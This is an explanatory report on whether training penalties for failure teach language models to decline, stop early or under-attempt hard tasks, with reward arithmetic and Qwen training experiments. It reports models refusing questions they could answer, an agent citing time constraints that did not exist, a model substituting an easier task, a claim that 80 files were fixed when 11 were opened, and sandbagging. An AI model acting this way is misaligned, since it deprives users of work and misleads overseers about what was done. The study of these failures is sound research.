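# Do penalties for failure teach AI models to avoid hard tasks?

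## What the hypothesis says and when declining pays

Developers train large language models partly by having them try tasks, grading the results, and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Failed attempts get low scores. The hypothesis is that models learn from this to avoid failure as well as to pursue success, and so attempt less than they could. They might decline hard tasks, stop early, or do a less demanding version of the work.

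The idea appears mostly in informal writing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What if the very training designed to protect us leads to unsafe behaviors?*, says training may produce models that optimise for avoiding failure when they should optimise for success. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws on heavy use of Anthropic's Claude models. It reports that the models tended to skip the parts of a job they were likely to get wrong, and tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check work rewarded them for leaving out parts where a failure would show. Neither piece reports a training experiment. Both infer a cause from the behaviour of finished models, which is weak evidence when several causes could produce the same behaviour.

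There is also good reason to doubt the hypothesis, because the better-known complaint about training is that it makes models guess too much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models do this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". So it matters a great deal how answers are scored and what a sensible test-taker would do under that scoring.

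### How training shapes a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large body of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which continues patterns but does not yet take requests. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, testers could not give a base model a question by itself; they had to show it three to eight or more worked examples first so that it would continue the pattern.

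Everything after that is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses, and it starts to behave like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example responses, and each one receives a number called the reward. A model's policy is how likely it is to give each possible response to any given prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

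Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on people's judgements of which response is better, and its score is the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a sum with the answer key or running tests on software. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that neither method directly teaches a model when not to answer. Human raters may find "I don't know" unhelpful, and the standard checking program scores it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

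Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, in effect penalises every failure, even when no points are deducted. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three of eight responses succeed and earn 1, while five fail and earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each failure has an advantage of −0.375 and becomes less likely. But an "I don't know" that also earns 0 would be discouraged just as strongly. For a model to learn avoidance from the reward, declining has to earn more than failing, and the rest of the theory depends on the size of that gap.

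### Three claims of different strength

People who say that penalties make models avoid hard tasks could mean any of three things.

The weakest version of the hypothesis is local avoidance, in which a model declines more often in the setting where training penalised its errors. This is nearly the same as claiming that reinforcement learning works. If wrong answers lose points and declining does not, a model that never declined questions it usually gets wrong would have learned nothing from the penalty.

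A stronger claim is that the model under-attempts, meaning that it attempts tasks less often, or less fully, than its chance of success and the stated payoffs justify. A model that does this earns less reward than it could, which needs a separate explanation because training is meant to raise reward.

The strongest claim, carry-over, is that avoidance a model learned under one reward rule also appears in tasks where the rule does not apply. This is the claim that would matter to someone whose coding assistant leaves half the job undone, because nobody is penalizing the assistant while they use it.

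Carry-over can happen even if the model was not too cautious during training. Suppose training has perfectly taught a model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, as the scoring rule required. The model then faces a task where it would succeed 60% of the time, with one point for success and no penalty for failure. If the old habit persists, it declines and forgoes 0.6 points on average. This is a realistic worry about fixed penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one penalty gives a model one operating point, and that adapting to other penalties for errors generally means retraining it or picking a different model.

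### Four forms of under-attempting

In this report, an attempt is a response in which the model tries to do the whole task as set, whether or not it succeeds. Models can fall short of this in at least four ways.

Models can decline openly by answering "I don't know" or "I can't do this", or by using a skip option if the test provides one. Many papers call this abstention. It is the easiest form of avoidance to count, and the theory fits it best.

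AI models can stop a task before finishing it. Redwood Research describes Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, doing this on large jobs. When an AI reviewer objected that parts were missing, the model would sometimes cite time constraints that did not exist.

They can substitute an easier task. In an example from the same essay, the user asked the model to make a program asynchronous (roughly, able to do other work while it waits) and to add ways to interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it added no way to interrupt the program. The existing tests still passed because they ran the same code as before.

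Models can also claim to have finished a task after putting in little effort. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to examine and fix. It reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. This anecdote is third-hand, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the behavior well.

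In the case of the 80 files, the model does too little work and also overstates it in its report. The overstatement matters because a grader can recognise an open refusal and score it under a separate rule, but will treat a hidden shortfall as an attempt and give it full marks if the grader doesn't notice the missing work.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Call λ the error penalty, and let p be the probability that the model's attempt would succeed. An attempt then earns, on average,

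p − (1 − p)λ.

Declining earns 0 for certain, so attempting pays when p − (1 − p)λ > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, also called Chow's threshold after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input rather than risk misclassifying it. Here is the rule for four penalties, with the average reward for attempting a task the model would get right 30% of the time and one it would get right 85% of the time.

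| Error penalty λ | Break-even probability | Average reward for attempting, p = 0.3 | Average reward for attempting, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −2.85 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0 the model never has a reason to decline a task it has any chance of getting right. At λ = 1 it should decline the harder task. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to decline, notes that this reward of +1, 0 and −1 fixes the threshold at one half, however difficult the training questions are. At λ = 9 the model should decline even the task it gets right 85% of the time.

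Rearranging the formula gives a task's break-even penalty, p/(1 − p), above which declining is the better choice. For the task with p = 0.3, it is about 0.43. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that a small model was right on 70.1% of the grade-school maths problems it answered, which gives a break-even penalty of 2.34 for a problem of average difficulty.

The break-even penalty is very small for the tasks that developers like to train on. *we need to rl less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the ideal training task as one that the model will probably fail on a single try but pass within 64. If the model succeeds about once in 64 attempts, the break-even penalty is roughly 0.016. On such tasks, almost any penalty for error makes declining the better reply, provided that the reward rule lets the model decline without penalty. Many training setups don't, and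 they count an unfinished answer or an "I don't know" as a failure.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises the most obvious difficulty for the hypothesis. It reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning scores responses as right or wrong and does not penalise guessing. In the terms above, λ = 0, so the model has no incentive to decline. Anyone who explains the behaviour of ordinary commercial models by penalties therefore has to identify the penalty. It could be explicit, or it could be implicit in the grading. If a reviewer marks down a visible error but overlooks an omission, then omitting is in effect a way of declining that is penalised less than failing.

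Papers write the rule in several ways, which can make them look more different than they are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets a threshold τ directly, and gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. Dividing everything by 0.15 recovers the first version, with a penalty of about 5.67. Kalai and colleagues would have tests state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which gives a penalty of 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75. This looks like a slip, since their formula gives 3.)

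They also note that human exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have long used such rules. A multiple-choice exam with five options and a quarter-point deduction has a break-even probability of 0.2. Blind guessing succeeds at the same rate, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer.

### When effort costs something

Attempting a hard task usually takes more work than declining it, and some rewards charge for work. Let an attempt cost c points whether or not it succeeds, and let declining cost nothing. Attempting now pays when p − (1 − p)λ − c > 0, which rearranges to

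p > (λ + c)/(1 + λ).

The effort penalty c raises the threshold by c/(1 + λ), so it has the most influence when the error penalty λ is small. With c = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.10 at λ = 0, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 at λ = 9. A large enough effort penalty produces avoidance even without an error penalty. At λ = 0 and c = 0.4, the model should decline the task with p = 0.3. Someone who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that training had penalized failure rather than effort.

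Such a charge has plausible sources. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation, for economic reasons. Redwood Research suggests a penalty on long responses as one possible cause of early stopping. Another possible cause is truncation, where training cuts off a response that exceeds the length limit and marks it as failed. A length penalty is part of c. Truncation lowers p for long attempts, so its effect on the decision also depends on λ.

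The same arithmetic covers the model that does a cheaper version of the task. Say the full version passes the grader with probability p at cost c, and the cheap version passes with probability q at a lower cost d. The cheap version pays better when

(p − q)(1 + λ) < c − d.

Raising the error penalty, λ, favours the full version over the shortcut if the full version is more likely to pass. For example, if the full version has a pass rate of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3, and the shortcut has a pass rate of 0.5 and a cost of 0.05, the shortcut is the better choice for the model when λ is below 1.5 and the worse choice when λ is above 1.5. But when the grader can't see what is missing, the shortcut may be more likely to pass because it has fewer places for visible errors. The shortcut is then the better choice at every penalty, and a higher penalty increases its advantage. Penalties for error can therefore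 increase or reduce hidden under-attempting, depending on what the grader catches.

### Sound judgement and under-attempting

A model is right to decline the 30% task at λ = 1, since attempting it would lose 0.4 points on average. If it declines the same task at λ = 0, with no penalty for effort, it gives up an average of 0.3 points. The two refusals may be worded identically. Declining is under-attempting only when the probability of success is above break-even, so one can't tell whether a refusal is under-attempting without knowing how likely the model was to succeed.

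To judge whether a model declines the right tasks, one has to estimate its chance of success on each task, or at least on each group of similar tasks. Counting refusals isn't enough, and neither is comparing the attempt rate, the share of tasks that the model attempts, with its average accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 50 that the model would get right 95% of the time and 50 that it would get right 15% of the time, and the penalty is 4.5. The best policy is to attempt only the 50 easy tasks, which would earn about 36 points on average. A model that attempted only the 50 hard ones would have the same attempt rate but lose about 184 points on average.

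Researchers test whether a model could have answered the questions it declined by using forced attempts, trials that remove the option to decline. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They trained a small model under a rule that penalised errors but let it decline without penalty, and it almost stopped answering a set of 500 questions. When they forced it to answer, sampling 256 responses to each question, it was right 94 to 97% of the time. For more than 430 of the questions, its chance of success was above the break-even probability with 95% confidence. Without the forced attempts, one could have concluded that the model declined because the questions were too hard for it or because training had damaged its knowledge.

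Forcing a model to attempt a task doesn't ensure that it tries hard. This hardly matters for a short factual question. But if a model does a week's programming work poorly when it isn't allowed to decline, it might lack the ability, or it might be under-attempting in one of the less visible ways. If it is under-attempting, the measured p will be too low, and the model's refusals will look more sensible than they were.

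A model can also decline too often because it underestimates its chances. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. A model that succeeds 85% of the time but acts as if its chance were 60% will decline at λ = 4.5. This counts as under-attempting because the definition uses the true chance, but the remedy would be better self-assessment, and the reward might not need to change.

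How a test offers the option to decline also affects whether models take it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) collects results in which the wording affected models' behavior more than the stakes did, including one where an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. A high rate of declining under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the payoffs. Varying the penalty while holding the wording fixed would help show whether it is.

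Tests with λ = 0 could avoid much of this problem, provided the model takes the stated rule at face value. If neither wrong answers nor effort carries a penalty, the model should attempt any task it has some chance of getting right, so the test doesn't need a precise measure of ability. The Effective Altruism Forum post used this design and reported that most of the chatbots it tried still skipped a few difficult puzzles. The post acknowledges that the models might have assumed a penalty for wrong answers because they were allowed to skip, but considers this unlikely.

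Even if careful measurement shows that a model under-attempts hard tasks, penalties for failure may not be the cause. The model may be imitating its pretraining text, in which people skip hard exam questions and give up on tedious jobs. Instruction tuning may have taught it that a good assistant writes cautious, apologetic refusals. It may be unable to do the task, or to keep track of a long one, and so have no better response. The cause may also be the settings under which a company runs the model. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed a spell of "laziness" in Claude Code to programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could), though Redwood Research doubts that intentional sabotage explains the behaviour it describes.

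## How learning from penalties can overshoot

A model could apply the break-even rule directly if it had accurate estimates of its chances of success, but reinforcement learning only moves it towards that rule through many small updates. Even a penalty that is correct in theory can therefore leave the model answering too few questions, depending on the details of the update.

### What a penalty does in a group of eight

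Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to one question, two right and six wrong. With no error penalty, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. With a penalty of λ = 1, each wrong answer gets a reward of −1, the average drops to −0.5, and the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. The penalty's only effect here is to double every advantage. In general, a penalty of λ multiplies every advantage by 1 + λ.

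Standard GRPO also divides these mean-centred advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The penalty doubles the spread as well, so the division cancels the doubling, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 at both penalties. GRPO only compares responses to the same question with each other, so if no response in the group can escape the penalty, even a large penalty doesn't teach the model to avoid hard questions.

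An "I don't know" in place of one of the six wrong answers would earn 0 under either rule. The mean-centred advantages for the resulting group and a few others are below.

| Responses in the group | λ | Right answer | Wrong answer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 6 wrong | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | none sampled |
| 2 right, 6 wrong | 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | none sampled |
| 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 decline | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
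| 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 decline | 1 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| 7 wrong, 1 decline | 1 | none sampled | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| 8 wrong | 1 | none sampled | 0 | none sampled |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes training encourage declining instead of discouraging it. A decline's advantage is always the negative of the group's average reward, so it is positive when the group's answers lose points overall. This happens when the share of right answers is below the break-even probability. The update on any single question therefore tends to push the model in the correct direction.

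With seven wrong answers and one decline, the decline gets a large advantage of +0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to about 2.65. In this group, the result is the same for any penalty above zero, so a penalty of 0.01 encourages declining as strongly as a penalty of 9.

Eight wrong answers give no signal at all, because every reward equals the average. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this kind of stall, though without an error penalty. They trained a small Qwen model to find paths through a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found a correct path, so it learned nothing, and three methods meant to help with rare rewards didn't get it started either. Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did. (Graphs with only two branches, or with branches only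 two nodes long, were no help. The model learned shortcuts that worked on those graphs alone.)

When every response in a group fails, training leaves the model's behaviour roughly unchanged. If errors are penalised and the model has the option to decline, this changes as soon as one response in the group declines, and training then reinforces only declining. A model's existing habit of occasionally saying "I don't know" could matter a lot, since GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already gives sometimes.

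Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. If a model makes one wrong tool call on the third turn of a long job, training discourages the dozens of sound steps after it just as much. By the same logic, it also discourages the opening words in which the model took the job on. Penalties on long tasks could therefore plausibly teach a model not to start them, although Zhang's survey doesn't test that.

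### The gate between answering and declining

Che and colleagues' small model ended up declining questions it could answer. They theorize that training on some questions changes what the model does on others, which could explain how this happens even if the update points the right way on each question.

They treat the choice between answering and declining as a gate. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and write it as

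a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

where v is a number that training adjusts. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −9.2 about once in 10,000 times. If m = p − (1 − p)λ is the average gain from answering, the question earns a × m on average, and the reward pushes v with a force of

a(1 − a)m.

The sign of m matches what the break-even rule requires, but the factor a(1 − a) shrinks towards zero as the model approaches always declining. A model that answers only once in 10,000 tries gets hardly any signal about answering.

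Developers often add a second term to the training objective that is supposed to prevent drastic changes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's current probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. This term is the KL anchor, and one would expect it to pull the model back if it stopped answering. For the gate, the pull is

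βa(1 − a)(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the starting value of v. The factor a(1 − a) appears again, so the pull fades together with the reward signal. The next table gives both forces for a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, at λ = 4.5, with a starting model that answers 88% of the time and β = 0.001.

| Probability of answering | Push towards declining | Anchor's pull towards answering |
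|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.00007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00034 | 0.000001 |

The two forces would balance only once v had fallen by 3,400, and by then the model would in practice never answer. For this starting model, total refusal adds only about 2.1 units of divergence, which becomes a penalty of 0.002 points once multiplied by β.

The overshoot is partly due to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual KL anchor averages over what the current model does, so answers that the model no longer gives barely count. A divergence averaged over what the starting model did would grow without limit as answering disappeared, and Che and colleagues show that it would keep the probability of answering at a small but nonzero level. Standard RLHF doesn't use that version. A bonus for varied responses, another common stabiliser, fades in the same way as the usual anchor.

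So far this explains why a closed gate stays closed. According to the theory, the gate closes on questions worth answering only if three conditions all hold, at least in the class of models that the researchers analyse.

For learning to overshoot, a model that answers every question must lose points on average over the training set. The model must also use a bounded readout shared by all questions, meaning that the same few parameters turn an internal signal with a limited range into the decision whether to answer. Finally, the model must be able to decline questions during training.

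If 80% of the training questions are hard (25% chance of success) and 20% are easy (95%), then at λ = 4.5 answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Because there are also four times as many hard questions, they push a shared gate down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up. The gate therefore closes for both kinds of question before the model has learned to treat them differently.

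This overshoot can't happen if each question has its own gate, with its own parameters. Che and colleagues prove that separate gates end up on the correct side of the break-even probability, except in a narrow band of near-ties whose width depends on β. In their simulation, separate gates agreed with the break-even rule at every point they checked. A language model can't have separate gates, because the same weights process every prompt. In this theory, the model attempts too few questions because it generalises incorrectly. The penalty is correct for the hard questions, but what the model learns from them also affects the easy ones.

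A developer who watched only the average training reward could also easily miss the collapse, because the reward would keep improving. A model that declines everything earns 0, which is better than the negative score it got for answering everything. The average reward therefore rises towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

In theory, the model eventually recovers from the collapse because the shared parameters slowly learn to separate easy questions from hard ones, but the recovery time grows exponentially with how much separation they must learn. In one simulation, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions and earned 0.199 points per question. After 10,000 units of training time, the penalty-trained gate still answered none. When the researchers removed the limit on the readout's range, the gate recovered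 by about that time. At λ = 1, the gate did not collapse, because the average chance of success in the simulation, 0.55, was above break-even.

### How normalisation changes the penalty

Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, behaves differently once answers become rare. In a group with seven declines and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty λ. On average, training therefore encourages answering only if the model is right more than half the time. Che and colleagues describe this as an effective penalty of 1.

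At a nominal penalty of 4.5, the model should decline any question on which its chance is below 0.82. In the rare-answer regime, training instead pushes it to answer everything above 0.5. The distortion is therefore towards over-attempting, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. For penalties below 1 the same formula works the other way. At λ = 0.25 the break-even probability is 0.2, so a model with a 40% chance should answer, but the effective penalty of 1 would push it to decline. (The researchers' own checks of the formula used penalties of 1 and above.)

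When there is more than about one answer per group, normalisation keeps the proper threshold but speeds up the collapse, so that the loss shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t. For questions with a chance of success between 0.5 and the proper threshold, training pushes the answer rate down when answers are common and up when they are rare, so the rate settles at a value set by the group size, not by the payoffs.

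Some training systems discard groups in which all the rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this leaves the expected push from the reward per sampled response exactly the same. If a model answers only one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only declines, so a system that discards them takes fewer but larger steps in the same direction.

### What happened in two Qwen models

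The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions that a program could grade. Che and colleagues began with a test that needed little compute, training only a small gate on a fixed signal taken from the model. The results fit the claims about normalisation well. Once answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Quadrupling the group size shifted the answer rate at which the behaviour changed by a factor of 3.79 (the theory predicts about 4).

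They then trained the whole model at λ = 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for declining, and a decline ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the probability of answering directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They chose the training questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model was right 15 to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%.

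In all three runs of the 1.5B model, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten optimiser steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. In these same runs, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer.

The reward signal from the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In a control run, the researchers repeated the training with the same random numbers and KL anchor but removed that signal. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout, in all three pairs of runs. This result is strong evidence for under-attempting as defined here, since the easy questions were well above break-even and the model had just been answering them.

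The final state of the collapsed models also fits the proposed mechanism. On a fixed set of test prompts, their reward gradient was zero, and the anchor's gradient was below 0.0000000002. In the control run, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

Grading errors made the hard questions look somewhat harder than they were. When the researchers checked 3,600 graded answers by hand, they found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong because they were in unexpected forms, such as aliases or other languages. They estimated the model's true accuracy on the hard questions at about 30 to 35%, compared with the program's 23%. Answering everything would still have lost points, so the explanation still holds, but some of the penalties that taught the model to decline were for correct answers.

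The 7B model's results are more complicated and come from only one run. Even before penalty training, when the model had the option to decline, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. During training, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell to near 0.0001 within ten steps and stayed there for roughly 6,000 more. The median recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and finished at 1.0, but the mean finished at 0.65, so the model was still refusing a good share of the easy questions. In the control run, the model went from answering about half of the easy questions to answering 93% within ten steps, and soon answered nearly all of them.

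The recovery suggests that the collapse is long but temporary, at least for this model. Developers would benefit from the recovery only if they trained long enough to reach it. A run that stopped at step 5,000 would have produced a model that refused nearly everything.

The experiment is good evidence that the effect can happen, but Che and colleagues acknowledge that it is narrow. They tested one family of models on short questions and chose the training mixture to satisfy their own condition. The models declined by producing a single designated symbol, and refusals in ordinary language weren't tested. Their proofs don't cover a transformer whose answers and refusals share all their parameters, although the trained models were of this kind and collapsed anyway. The proofs also leave out several features of production training, such as limits on how far one update can move the model. The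 full-model runs compared each response with the average of the others but didn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the effective penalty of 1 has support from the small gate but not yet from a whole language model trained with GRPO.

Other groups, including the TIAR group, trained models at λ = 1 and reported fewer wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues reply that those training sets may not have met the condition that answering every question loses points overall. This reply is reasonable, and anyone with the training data can check it by comparing the model's average accuracy with the break-even probability.

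Some evidence suggests that the condition is common on difficult material. The researchers cite a 2025 leaderboard that scored right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and refusals 0, on which only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. They argue that training the other models under this rule would initially move them towards refusal. This assumes that each model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a sharp threshold, an assumption they call the least rigorous step in that part of their analysis.

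### The hot stove effect

An older argument for overshooting needs no gate or anchor. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. A learner that has a bad early experience with an option tends to avoid it, and so never learns if the option is better than it seemed. If the early experience is misleadingly good, the learner keeps trying the option and discovers that it is worse than it seemed. Excessive pessimism therefore lasts longer than excessive optimism, even if the learner has no built-in dislike of risk.

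The bias can arise even if the learner only tries an option less often after bad results, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. The average of all the learner's results is then −0.141 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average. A bad start has a large weight in the final average because only one more result follows it. The bias fades as the number of samples grows.

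A model that fails at hard tasks and stops attempting them seems a lot like the learner in the hot stove story, but that learner decides what to sample, whereas developers choose a language model's training tasks. The model can't avoid being given hard questions. It can decline to answer them, though, and then it doesn't learn whether its answer would have been right.

Theorists call this arrangement apple tasting. The learner receives each item and finds out whether it is good only by accepting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of problems that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every correct label, is still learnable with this one-sided feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) defines a version in which the learner also picks the items, which is closer to the hot stove story. So missing feedback doesn't by itself make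 excessive caution inevitable, but the learner needs a strategy that makes up for it. One common strategy is to accept some items at random even though they look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an algorithm that does this to catch classifier errors that would otherwise go undetected. Forcing a language model to attempt tasks it would otherwise avoid during training would serve the same purpose.

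GRPO already does some of this as a side effect of sampling responses at random. If the model answers 10% of the time, a group of eight responses contains at least one answer 57% of the time. That falls to about 8% if the model answers 1% of the time, and to less than 1% if it answers 0.1% of the time. The hot stove effect should therefore stay mild until the model has nearly stopped answering, and then become severe.

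The hot stove effect also can't explain how the collapse in the Qwen models began. Those models were right more than 90% of the time on the easy questions, so they had no run of bad luck there, and when the researchers removed the signal from the hard questions, the avoidance never appeared. The effect better explains why avoidance persists than why it starts. It might matter most when a model learns to decline a kind of task early in training and later becomes able to do it, or when an agent decides which parts of a job to take on.

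Experiments on people give mixed support. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) describe "learning traps", which are false beliefs that persist despite extensive experience. In one such task, people chose whether to approach each bee in a series, and they had to combine two features to tell friendly bees from dangerous ones. Fewer than a quarter learned the correct rule when they saw outcomes only after approaching, while most learned it when they saw every outcome. This is fairly close to the language model's situation, because the experimenters chose which bees people met, and people's avoidance spread to friendly bees that shared a feature with dangerous ones.

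More avoidance isn't always worse, though. In *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, people who got no feedback after skipping a trial skipped more of the trials that could end in punishment than people who did get feedback, but they also made more optimal responses overall. Missing feedback explains only part of the pessimism. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports that people adapted more slowly to an improving option than to a worsening one, even when they saw the results of options they hadn't chosen. With this full feedback, they made the better choice 52% of the time in the improving condition and 64% in the worsening one. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they did so 44% and 67% of the time, so missing feedback roughly doubled the gap, from 12 to 23 percentage points.

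Denrell and March point out that learners can reduce the hot stove effect by adapting more slowly or less precisely. They then give up on good options less often, but they also persist longer with bad ones. For a language model, this would mean more wrong answers on questions it should decline.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports a probability c that its answer is right. A separate rule, applied only after deployment, withholds answers whose reported confidence is below the break-even probability. Because the model can't decline during training, it can't learn to do so, and it gets feedback even on questions it would otherwise have declined. Developers can also change the threshold without retraining, which would deal with the carry-over that a single fixed penalty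 can cause.

Training scores the model's reported confidence, c, with the Brier rule, which awards 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when c equals p, the model's chance of being right. If p is 0.3, the model loses 0.21 points on average by reporting 0.3 and 0.57 by reporting 0.9. The gradient of the expected score with respect to c is 2(p − c), which weakens only as c approaches p.

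On its own, this rule would give a model a new reason to under-perform. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 at p = 0.4 and 0.91 at p = 0.1. It could therefore raise its score on a hard question by becoming less accurate and reporting the lower chance. Adding a bonus for right answers fixes this, and Che and colleagues show that the bonus has to be worth more than 1 point for higher accuracy to raise the score at every value of p.

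In their 1.5B runs, they set the bonus at 2 and used the same mixture of questions that had produced the collapse. The share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single 7B run, the two figures ended at 98% and 94%. The opposite had happened with the option to decline. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, and didn't test whether the model could state it in words.

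*Beyond Binary Rewards* did test confidence stated in words. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B base model with a version of GRPO and no KL anchor. Their reward gave equal weight to a right answer and to the Brier score. A model that honestly states its chance of success, p, gets an average reward of p². Higher accuracy therefore always raises the expected reward, but the incentive to improve fades as p approaches zero. This is the borderline case in Che and colleagues' analysis, and any problems would be most likely to appear on very hard questions.

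The average results showed no problem. One test used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had deleted. The model reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% under ordinary right-or-wrong training. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 56.2% and the gap was 0.21, compared with 53.9% and 0.46 under ordinary training.

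A gap of 0.21 would still put many questions on the wrong side of a threshold such as 0.82. The experiment also gave models no option to decline, so it shows that they can learn to report confidence without losing accuracy, but not that this stops them from avoiding hard tasks.

The fix also depends on reliable grading. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check, because a model acting as judge might give credit for hedged text, which would distort the incentive to report honestly. The fix is less practical for long tasks. Answering a trivia question before reporting low confidence takes almost no work, but a model that had to program for a week before it could report a 20% chance of success would waste most of that work. Developers would probably want it to estimate its chances before starting, but neither experiment tested that.

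## Training experiments with an option to decline

Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions that, according to their theory, would make a model stop answering. Most other researchers who give a model the option to decline during training want it to decline only the questions it would get wrong. Those researchers' experiments are a better guide to how often penalties make a model decline too many questions when nobody is trying to make it stop answering.

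### Logic puzzles at six penalties

The most detailed experiments come from Mohamadi and colleagues, who call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people who either always tell the truth (knights) or always lie (knaves), and the model has to work out who is which from their statements. They trained a separate model at each of six error penalties (λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20) on 80,000 puzzles, and "I don't know" always earned 0. They classed a third of the puzzles as hard because the statements were more complicated, but the model never saw these labels. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they turned the KL anchor off.

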